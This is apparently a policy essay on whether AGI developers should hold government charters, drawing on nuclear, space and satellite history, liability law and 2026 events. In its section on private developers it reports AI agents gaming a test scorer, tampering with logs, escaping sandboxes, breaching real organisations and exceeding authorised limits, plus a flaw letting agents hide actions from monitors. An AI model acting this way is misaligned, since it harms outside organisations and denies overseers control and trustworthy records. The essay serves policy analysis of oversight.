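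The armed forces had their own communications satellite system, which they began developing in 1962, the year of the Act, according to a Space Force history. The armed forces put 26 small satellites into orbit between 1966 and 1968 and used them to send voice messages and photographs to support operations in Southeast Asia. The Act expressly allowed separate systems to meet "unique governmental needs". The Defense Communications Engineering Center distinguished military requirements from commercial ones, so a single system would have been a compromise for both sides.

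Foreign partners gave the United States another reason to keep COMSAT's system civilian. COMSAT took part in the 1964 negotiations that created Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the satellites. The Department of State's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues* includes the American position for talks with European and Canadian officials. The United States was asking those governments to join a shared network, and many would have objected to an American plan to use it in the Vietnam War.

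The separation was incomplete. NASA leased Intelsat circuits to support the Apollo missions, and the government was the largest single customer of American telecommunications carriers, according to *Telecommunications (Domestic Satellite) October December 1969* (1969), another set of official papers. COMSAT sold its circuits wholesale to those carriers, so some military messages probably travelled over its satellites without appearing in its sales records. A communications company can also keep its civilian business while giving intelligence agencies access to its customers' messages, as American telephone companies later did.

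COMSAT therefore kept to its civilian purpose in what it built and sold, though its satellites may have carried some non-civilian traffic. Where it did stray from its public duties, it did so for profit. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Satellite Corporation* describes it as having historically favoured the business side of its mandate. COMSAT's record provides little evidence about safety, because a faulty communications satellite endangers hardly anyone.

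### Conditions that favour redirection

| | AEC weapons plants | Space Shuttle | COMSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was the main customer? | The armed forces | NASA, but the economic case needed military satellites | Telecommunications carriers |
| Could the military go elsewhere? | No | Yes, it had its own rockets | Yes, it built its own satellites |
| How much was secret? | Almost everything | Some payloads | Little |
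| Was there an outside safety regulator? | Not until the 1980s | No | No, and there was little need for one |
| Did foreign partners have a say? | No | Not in the main design decisions | Yes, through Intelsat |
| What happened? | Weapons came first | The military shaped the design | The company stayed mostly civilian |

COMSAT shows that a company with a government charter and directors appointed by the president does not have to end up working for the military, and the AEC shows that civilian leaders are not enough to prevent it. But three cases cannot show how likely a chartered AGI developer is to be redirected.

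The three cases also cannot show which condition caused the outcomes. Five conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and three cases cover at most three of them. The AEC and COMSAT differed in nearly every row of the table, so any one of those differences, or several together, might explain why their outcomes differed. Famous cases are also a biased sample, because historians and investigators pay more attention to bombs and fatal accidents than to agencies that worked uneventfully.

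Arguments about AGI usually pay too little attention to whether the military has other suppliers. The Atomic Energy Commission had a monopoly on nuclear materials, so the armed forces had to get their bombs through it. A centralised AGI project would have a similar monopoly on frontier AI. With several chartered companies, one could more easily refuse military work, as long as another was willing to do it.

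Letting the armed forces build their own system, as the 1962 Act did, would protect a civilian developer's mission more directly. But a military developer would add another competitor to the race, probably the most secretive one. A separate military system would also be harder to justify for AI than it was for satellites, because the same AI model can, with little modification, write a business report or help plan an air strike. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over how it may use the company's models suggests that the armed forces would still want the civilian product.

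Foreign partners might be a stronger check if they have real power over the project, such as the kill switches in Forethought's international proposal. A charter for a purely American company would give foreign governments no such power.

An outside safety regulator might have stopped the AEC from dumping waste in rivers and canyons, though it would not have stopped the commission from making bombs. The 1974 reform gave civilian reactors an independent regulator but left out the weapons plants, where secrecy and production pressure were greatest. Legislators would repeat that mistake if they exempted classified work from an AI charter. Inspectors would need security clearances, authority to halt both military and commercial projects, and a way to report to Congress independently of the agency they were inspecting.

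## Liability protection for government-linked firms

Regulators can penalize a careless developer, and the people it harms can sue it. Filing a lawsuit does not require a security clearance. Critics of charters and public ownership fear that developers close to the government would escape these lawsuits and lose a reason to be careful.

Most such claims would be for a tort, a wrongful act that injures someone or damages property. Under a negligence rule, a company pays damages only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Either rule gives a company a reason to take precautions that no inspector has thought of, so liability can fill some of the gaps that a charter leaves.

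Tort liability is a clumsy tool, though. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) reports that only about half the money awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims. The federal vaccine-injury programme, which handles claims without ordinary lawsuits, delivers an estimated 85%. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so courts seldom establish what happened. But a company that settles still pays, and deterrence depends more on what the company loses than on who receives it.

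Government ties can weaken the deterrent effect of liability. Immunity bars a lawsuit, a cap limits the damages, and an indemnity makes the state pay them. A company may also have a defence if it did what the government ordered.

### What a cap does to spending on care

Suppose an accident would cause $16 billion of harm and has an 8% chance of happening if a company takes no precautions. Each precaution costs $100 million and halves the remaining chance. A company that must pay for all the harm buys three precautions. The third cuts the chance from 2% to 1%, which saves $160 million in expected damages. A fourth would save only $80 million, less than it costs.

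If the law caps damages at $4 billion, the first precaution still saves $160 million, but the second saves only $80 million. The company therefore buys only the first, and the chance of an accident is 4% instead of 1%. It spends $200 million less on precautions, but the expected harm rises by $480 million.

The best-known liability cap is in the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because companies were unwilling to build reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them. Operators of large reactors must carry $500 million of insurance for each site. If claims exceed that, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With roughly 95 reactors, the total is about $16 billion. If claims exceeded that total, victims would depend on Congress for more money.

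The company that caused the accident would pay only a small part of this. If it owned one reactor, its share would be about $166 million, or 1% of the total, plus any increase in its insurance premiums. It would also lose the income from the reactor, which Hausman considers a strong reason to be careful. Sharing the bill does give every owner a reason to press careless operators to improve. A law that made AI developers pay for one another's accidents might do the same.

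### Companies that could not pay anyway

A company worth $4 billion would buy only one precaution even without a cap, because it cannot lose more than it has. This is the usual reply to anyone who relies on lawsuits to prevent catastrophes. Suppose the accident would cause $1.6 trillion of harm, with the same odds and the same precautions:

| Most the company could lose | Precautions it buys | Remaining chance of the accident |
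|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | 1 | 4% |
| $100 billion | 6 | 0.125% |
| $1.6 trillion | 10 | 0.008% |

For society, ten precautions are worth their cost, but no company in the table takes all ten unless it could pay the full $1.6 trillion. A rule requiring all ten would work on any company that could afford their $1 billion cost. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that safety regulation has the advantage over liability where companies could not pay for the harm or might never face a lawsuit. A disaster that destroyed the courts would meet the second condition, because no one could sue for damages.

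However, the regulator has to know which ten precautions to require, and nobody knows that yet for AGI. In the table, a rich company that could lose $100 billion buys six precautions, but it would buy only one if its liability were capped at $4 billion. So a developer's inability to pay for a catastrophe is a good reason to add a safety rule, but not to reduce what the developer could lose.

### Immunity for telephone companies

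In January 2006 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued AT&T on behalf of its customers, alleging that the company had helped the National Security Agency intercept their communications without warrants. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case, *Hepting v. AT&T*, that July.

In 2008, Congress amended the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to protect companies sued for helping with surveillance. A court had to dismiss the case if the Attorney General certified one of several facts. These included that the company had not helped, or that it had helped with a programme against terrorism that the president authorised between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007, and had been assured in writing that the programme was lawful. A judge could reject a certification that lacked substantial evidence, but did not have to decide whether the surveillance had been legal.

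The judge dismissed *Hepting* in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011. Customers could still sue the government, but the main suit failed years later, largely because the evidence was secret.

AT&T was a private company with no special charter, so this kind of protection does not require one. It is also the most worrying of the four for anyone who fears an abusive government. A company that might have to pay its customers has a reason to check whether a government request is legal and to refuse improper ones. That incentive is weaker if the company expects Congress to shield it from liability later. A company that relied in good faith on an official assurance in an emergency arguably deserves protection, but a law could provide it by making the government pay the customers instead.

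### When the government pays

Under Price-Anderson's separate rules for Department of Energy contractors, the department agreed to indemnify the companies that ran the nuclear weapons plants. In 1990, people who owned land near the Rocky Flats plant, where plutonium had escaped, sued its past operators, Dow Chemical and Rockwell. The case ended 26 years later in a $375 million settlement, which taxpayers paid because of the indemnity.

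An indemnity is better for victims than immunity because they are compensated. It is no better for deterrence unless the government supervises the contractor closely, which it failed to do at the weapons plants. Without that supervision, the contractor has the soft budget constraint that Kornai described.

Fines can restore some of the incentive. Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 to environmental crimes at Rocky Flats and paid an $18.5 million fine. In 1988, Congress had let the Department of Energy fine indemnified contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules. But it exempted several operators, including the University of California at Los Alamos, whose safety record had once been the worst in the complex. Congress repealed the exemption in 2005.

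### Work done to government order

The U.S. Supreme Court created the fourth protection in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required it to open outward. The Court ruled that a supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

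In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court kept this defence narrow. In 2016 a Taliban operative working under the military contractor Fluor set off a bomb at an American base in Afghanistan, killing five people and wounding 17. The Army had approved his employment despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban. But its investigation mainly blamed Fluor, whose lax supervision let him take tools he did not need, build the bomb on the base and go undetected for nearly an hour.

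Winston Hencely, a soldier disabled in the attack, sued Fluor. An appeals court rejected his claim because it arose from a contractor's work in a war zone. In April 2026 the Supreme Court revived the claim by six votes to three, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct Hencely complained of.

The justices returned to an example from *Boyle* to explain the limits of the defence. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only how much it must cool, the manufacturer is still responsible for leaving out a safety feature. Most contracts for AI models would probably resemble that order, because officials can say what a model must do, but nobody can precisely specify the billions of learned numbers that produce its behaviour.

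A developer would have a better defence if the Pentagon ordered it to remove a particular safeguard, such as a filter that blocked certain requests, and somebody was harmed as a result. The duty to warn would be useful here, because a developer that hid a known danger from the Pentagon would lose its protection.

### Suing a public developer

The federal government is immune from lawsuits unless Congress consents. In the Federal Tort Claims Act, Congress consented to many lawsuits, but not to claims over officials' discretionary decisions or the armed forces' combat activities. If a government department ran a centralised project, its decision about how much testing to do might well count as discretionary, and people harmed by poor testing could then be unable to sue the government.

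A public corporation can be easier to sue. The law that created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) lets it "sue and be sued". In 2013 Gary Thacker's boat hit a power line that TVA workers were raising from a river, seriously injuring him and killing his passenger. TVA claimed the government's immunity for discretionary decisions, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019). When TVA does commercial work, such as supplying electricity, people can sue it as they would a private company. It may have immunity for a governmental activity, but only if a lawsuit would seriously interfere with it.

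A public AI developer with the same clause would probably be liable for the models it sold to businesses, but its liability for work it did for the police or the army would be less clear. Damages would also deter it less if taxpayers covered them. TVA pays its costs mainly from electricity sales, whereas a laboratory funded by annual appropriations could ask Congress for more money.

### Protection for certified AI developers

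Ball, a policy researcher at Fathom and two other organisations, wants to offer AI developers liability protection in exchange for meeting higher standards. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit the developers that chose to join every year. A certified developer could not be sued in tort for harm caused by other people misusing its models.

Ball defends this with a comparison to utilities. Victims can sue an electricity company if a power line it neglected starts a fire, but not if a criminal uses its electricity to commit fraud. He argues that AI will have even more uses than electricity, so almost any harm could be traced back to a developer. Plaintiffs would also tend to sue the richest company involved, even if a smaller one was more to blame. He gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built with models from Alibaba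 and Anthropic. If it caused harm, he thinks Anthropic would be the easiest target.

AI developers have more control over misuse than electricity companies do, which weakens the comparison. A developer can train a model to refuse some requests and can monitor others, while an electricity company cannot tell which customers are using its power to commit fraud. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards that only developers can take primary responsibility for.

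The protection he proposes would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, breaches of statutes such as consumer protection laws, or harm from a developer's own use of its models. A developer would therefore still be liable if a model escaped during internal testing and defrauded people, which is one of the accidents that people worried about AGI fear most.

For misuse, the liability shield's effect on safety depends on the certification standard. In the first example above, a company with full liability buys three precautions. If certification required only two, the company could drop the third without being grossly negligent, and the shield would make an accident twice as likely. If certification required four, the public would be safer than under liability alone.

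Ball's plan, like the FRONTIER Act, would let the government revoke a negligent certifier's licence. Under Ball's plan, all of the certifier's clients would then lose their protection, which would give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But if most of the large developers used the same certifier, the commission might hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits at once.

He also suggests a weaker version that would give developers full protection only below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above it, courts could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, or the protection could end altogether. Ending it there would do the opposite of Price-Anderson, which protects companies from the largest claims, and would leave rich developers with a strong reason to prevent the worst accidents.

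### OpenAI's request

In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI suggested that companies could voluntarily let the US AI Safety Institute review their models, according to Insurance Journal. In exchange, the government could give them "liability protections including preemption from state based regulations that focus on frontier model security". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said part of the incentive should be "that you don't have to go through the state stuff".

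A law meant only to exempt AI developers from state regulation can also block victims' lawsuits if it is drafted carelessly, because tort law is mostly state law. According to a Senate Commerce Committee document, a proposed federal bar on states "regulating" AI would have this effect. The document argues that the Supreme Court has read that word to include common law and product liability claims, so people who suffered catastrophic injuries would have no recourse against the developer.

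Later drafts avoid the problem to different degrees. Hendrix notes that the June 2026 House draft would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development but keep generally applicable laws, which would normally include negligence law. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but according to the National Law Review it would expressly preserve common law, impose a duty of care and allow private enforcement. By contrast, the law firm Latham & Watkins describes the White House's nonbinding March 2026 framework as calling for broad preemption of state AI laws.

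### Whether a charter brings a shield

Rep. Pramila Jayapal's framework would create a charter without liability protection. According to her office, the framework would not preempt or replace federal, state or local laws, and would help plaintiffs by confirming how those laws apply to AI. State attorneys general could also enforce the federal requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Even so, a charter could weaken some claims by accident. Ball points out that many states have reformed their tort laws, and some of these reforms give companies a defence if a federal regulator approved their product or they met federal standards. A developer could argue that federal approval of its model qualifies it for such a defence. Jayapal's framework would leave state law alone, so it might leave these defences in place. The charter law could prevent this with one sentence stating that approval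 is no defence to a claim for damages.

Government ties do not automatically protect a firm from liability. Protection generally depends on what the government agrees to give. In *Hencely*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that states may regulate federal contractors like any other company unless Congress provides otherwise. During the Second World War, the Court let a state apply its milk prices to a company that supplied soldiers on a military base. Congress has expressly protected some contractors, including those that tested atomic weapons.

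Ownership does not predict who gets protection either. Congress gave immunity to private telephone companies and capped the liability of private reactor owners, while the federally owned TVA can be sued. The government wanted secret help with surveillance from the telephone companies and nuclear power from the reactor owners. The armed forces could come to depend on an AI developer in the same way, whether or not it held a charter.

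A charter would give such a developer regular opportunities to bargain for liability protection. At each renewal vote under Jayapal's plan, a company the Pentagon could not do without could ask for a liability cap or an indemnity in exchange for accepting new safety conditions. Congress might find that hard to refuse, but it would at least have to vote on the protection in public, before an accident. In AT&T's case, Congress granted immunity two years after customers had sued.

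## How private AI developers handled safety under competition

No AGI developer holds a charter yet, so researchers have none to study. But supporters claim that a charter would improve on how private developers behave now, and there is plenty of evidence about that behavior from 2026. Anthropic weakened a safety promise. Both Anthropic and OpenAI lost control of AI agents during tests, then paused some of their work and asked for rules that would also bind their rivals.

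Both companies had some legal duties, so their record shows how firms behave under light regulation rather than none. Victims could sue them, and Anthropic (2026) notes that California, New York and the European Union had started to require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

### A pledge that depended on rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of if-then rules. For example, if a model became capable enough to help make dangerous weapons, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not get adequate safeguards ready in time.

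Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the 2013 racing model, likewise, a leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the revision. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Second, politicians had turned against regulation. Third, no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report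 that called protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

The third reason is only partly about competition. If nobody can build a safeguard, removing rivals would not change that. But in that case the old pledge would have required Anthropic to stop, and stopping harms a developer mainly because its rivals continue.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It replaces some firm commitments with public goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress toward them. It also requires a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

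Holden Karnofsky, giving his personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), notes that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and 8 July. Under a charter, the company would need the government's agreement to change a condition, but officials would have had the same trouble deciding whether a model had crossed an ambiguous threshold.

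Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build filters against chemical and biological weapons requests, at what it considers a reasonable cost. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, which those companies' published frameworks support. Competition can spread safeguards that place little burden on developers, but Anthropic's revision of the policy suggests that competition is much less likely to sustain demanding ones.

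### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

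OpenAI had put about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to isolate them, but the agents communicated on an unauthorised message board. They developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings. They then worked for days on ways to make the scoring system accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

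The damage was small, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over much of the internet's computing within six to 12 months. He urged every developer to act as if the breach had been its own.

Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). It found these cases in a broad review after the breach, so the number partly depends on how thoroughly OpenAI searched.

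These incidents show that the companies' agents had become better at escaping than the companies were at containing them, but not that either company skipped a precaution to beat a rival. Both companies may have had the same kind of failure because they were rushing, or because agents are hard to contain. If agents are hard to contain, a public laboratory would have the same problem.

A deeper investigation might distinguish between these explanations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators need to rerun the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A developer can refuse all of this today, but a charter could require it.

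However, a charter that controlled only releases would not have prevented the breach. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the model that escaped was unreleased, so the federal approval in Jayapal's framework would have come too late. To prevent a similar incident, inspectors would need authority over training and internal tests.

### What the companies stopped

After the breach, OpenAI paused some of its training and moved resources to safety. The companies then stopped or delayed work several more times:

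| Company and date | What it stopped or delayed | What came before | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training of its latest models for deployment | Hugging Face breach | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier training environments and outside cyber tests | Breaches during its own tests | Several weeks for the training environments |
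| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | No new date announced at the time |
| Anthropic, November | First stage of training for its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

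The September training pause is the best-documented case. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents used unknown software flaws and misconfigured services to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

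OpenAI could therefore identify specific faults and repairs, but it decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported other weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, they had not verified the fixes.

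The August pause looks less successful. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August but had to stop again just over three weeks later because another model had reached the internet. A regulator might have insisted on a longer search for faults, or it might have missed the configuration error too.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger case of restraint because OpenAI gave up a planned launch over test results. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. However, the decision came soon after two escapes, when another failure would have been especially embarrassing.

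Anthropic's November delay is the clearest exception to the pattern of stopping after something goes wrong. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company postponed the start of training from November to January and might wait longer. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, planned to add more than 100 others, and found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. That count is weak evidence of how serious the problems were, but the company evidently spent some of the time on repairs.

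All these pauses are much shorter than the delay Amodei thinks is necessary. In his September essay, he argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. Anthropic would need almost nine six-week delays to gain one year, even if each set progress back the full six weeks.

When Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down, Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, replied that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). If he is right, a pause in releases could leave companies with stronger secret AI systems, which make pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

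### Asking for rules that bind everyone

In July, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" argued that each company and country faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI progress, and that the world lacked the tools to slow all the leading developers together. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reprinted the letter.

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. The second step is harder for companies to take without government help. Amodei called some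 forms of coordination "legally challenging", and agreements between competitors to limit what they produce can violate antitrust law.

On 30 November both companies went further. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that OpenAI did not know what standards its rivals followed. They asked for shared limits on how far AI could surpass people, and said developers could relax the limits as safeguards improved.

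Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that the first limit would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggested comparing models partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity would give companies a common scale if they used the same text and counted words the same way. But it measures general ability, and two models with equal scores could differ greatly in how often they deceive their monitors.

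Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) the same day. He rejected a complete stop as "infeasible and undesirable" but proposed a law with some of the powers charter supporters want. Developers would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could block training, internal use or release. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work.

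Anthropic adopted a shorter wait for itself of 14 days, which it may later increase, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). That is between about a sixth and a quarter of the wait Amodei would require by law. Anthropic may think it can't wait longer while its rivals have no such rule, or it may just be starting with a cautious trial. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and argues that self-regulation is insufficient because one company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone.

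A company's request for regulation can also serve its own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A limit on everyone's progress could help the leader keep its position. OpenAI had just lost time to a pause that its rivals did not have to match, so it too would gain from a common rule. These interests do not make the proposals wrong, but they are reasons not to let the companies write the thresholds.

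Amodei also believes in a "race to the top", in which a successful company pressures others to copy its safety practices. He concedes that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this influence doesn't justify the acceleration if even the best company's practices are inadequate, especially since Amodei admits that a company can set an example without being first.

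Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Sanders want much more than pacing, and have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Casar responded to Amodei in a post, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

### Judging a charter against this record

The pauses disprove the strongest claim for charters, that competition prevents private developers from stopping. Anthropic even delayed a model nine months after giving up its pledge to pause. But the companies chose when to stop, mostly after an incident, and when to start again. Their executives now argue that leaving these decisions to the companies is not enough. On balance, the 2026 record supports binding rules for all frontier developers more strongly than it supports charters, because a general safety law could impose the same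 waiting periods and inspections.

The record cannot show how many incidents a chartered developer would have had. Nobody knows how many agent tests each company ran, so even OpenAI's and Anthropic's incident rates cannot be compared. Most of this evidence also comes from two developers, and one may disclose more than the other.

It is also uncertain how much of the restraint was voluntary. Both companies knew that legislators were considering tougher laws, and they may have been cautious partly to influence or avoid those laws. If so, their record already reflects some of the effect of regulation, and comparing it with a chartered developer's record would understate what government pressure achieves.

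A charter with Amodei's 60-day minimum would require 46 more days than Anthropic's current rule. Whether the extra time would improve safety depends on what testers could find in it. OpenAI's agents found several ways out of its systems during a pause of only 11 days, but nobody has published an estimate of how many they missed.

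## Government pressure on AI developers without charters

While Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for binding rules, the federal government was already pressuring developers by other means. In 2026 it barred Anthropic from military work, restricted a model the company had already released, and discussed taking shares in the industry. These episodes show how much political control officials can have over developers that have no charter.

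Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually begins with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts and national-security vetoes rather than a seizure. By that definition, he thinks it has already begun. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes soft nationalisation as present American policy. It cites as an early step a 2023 order in which President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. It predicts that officials will next seek a say over some training runs and releases, then classified development and priority access to developers' systems in a crisis. Developers would remain private but work much as defence contractors do.

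Reporting requirements are weak evidence of political control because an ordinary safety law would need them too. The disputes of 2026 are more revealing because the government and a developer wanted different things.

### The Pentagon's demand

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By January 2026, the contract terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. While these restrictions were in place, the Pentagon gave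 the company a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do with Americans' data. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

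The Pentagon's objection was mainly about who should decide how the military uses AI. Its spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, Fox News reported in *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong with officials who answer to the president and the public. A supplier that can withhold or limit a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. This is a strong argument for choosing another supplier, which everyone agreed the Pentagon could do, but a much weaker one for punishing the old supplier.

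On 24 February 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later noted that these threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. The government never invoked the Act against Anthropic, so the courts did not have to decide whether the government can use it to force a developer to drop a restriction.

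Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with defence. Agencies outside the dispute, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the federal housing finance regulator, banned or dropped Claude.

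Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later his under secretary, Emil Michael, was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

COMSAT's history suggested that a company can refuse military work more easily if the armed forces have another supplier. The Pentagon had one in OpenAI, which announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Anthropic kept its two restrictions but was still punished.

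### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts, which reached opposite results on largely the same facts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Which court ruled? | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
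| What did it decide? | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Why did it think the government had acted? | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| How did it treat the skipped procedures? | As harmful | As harmless |

In California, Judge Rita Lin asked whether the government had retaliated against protected speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the penalties and that they were severe enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking. The government then had to show that it would have imposed the same penalties anyway, and Lin found that it had not shown this. Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" in his announcement, and Michael complained of its hostility in the press in his memo justifying the designation.

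The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and so gave up the most obvious safety reason for treating Anthropic differently from its rivals. The government relied instead on a lack of trust in the company.

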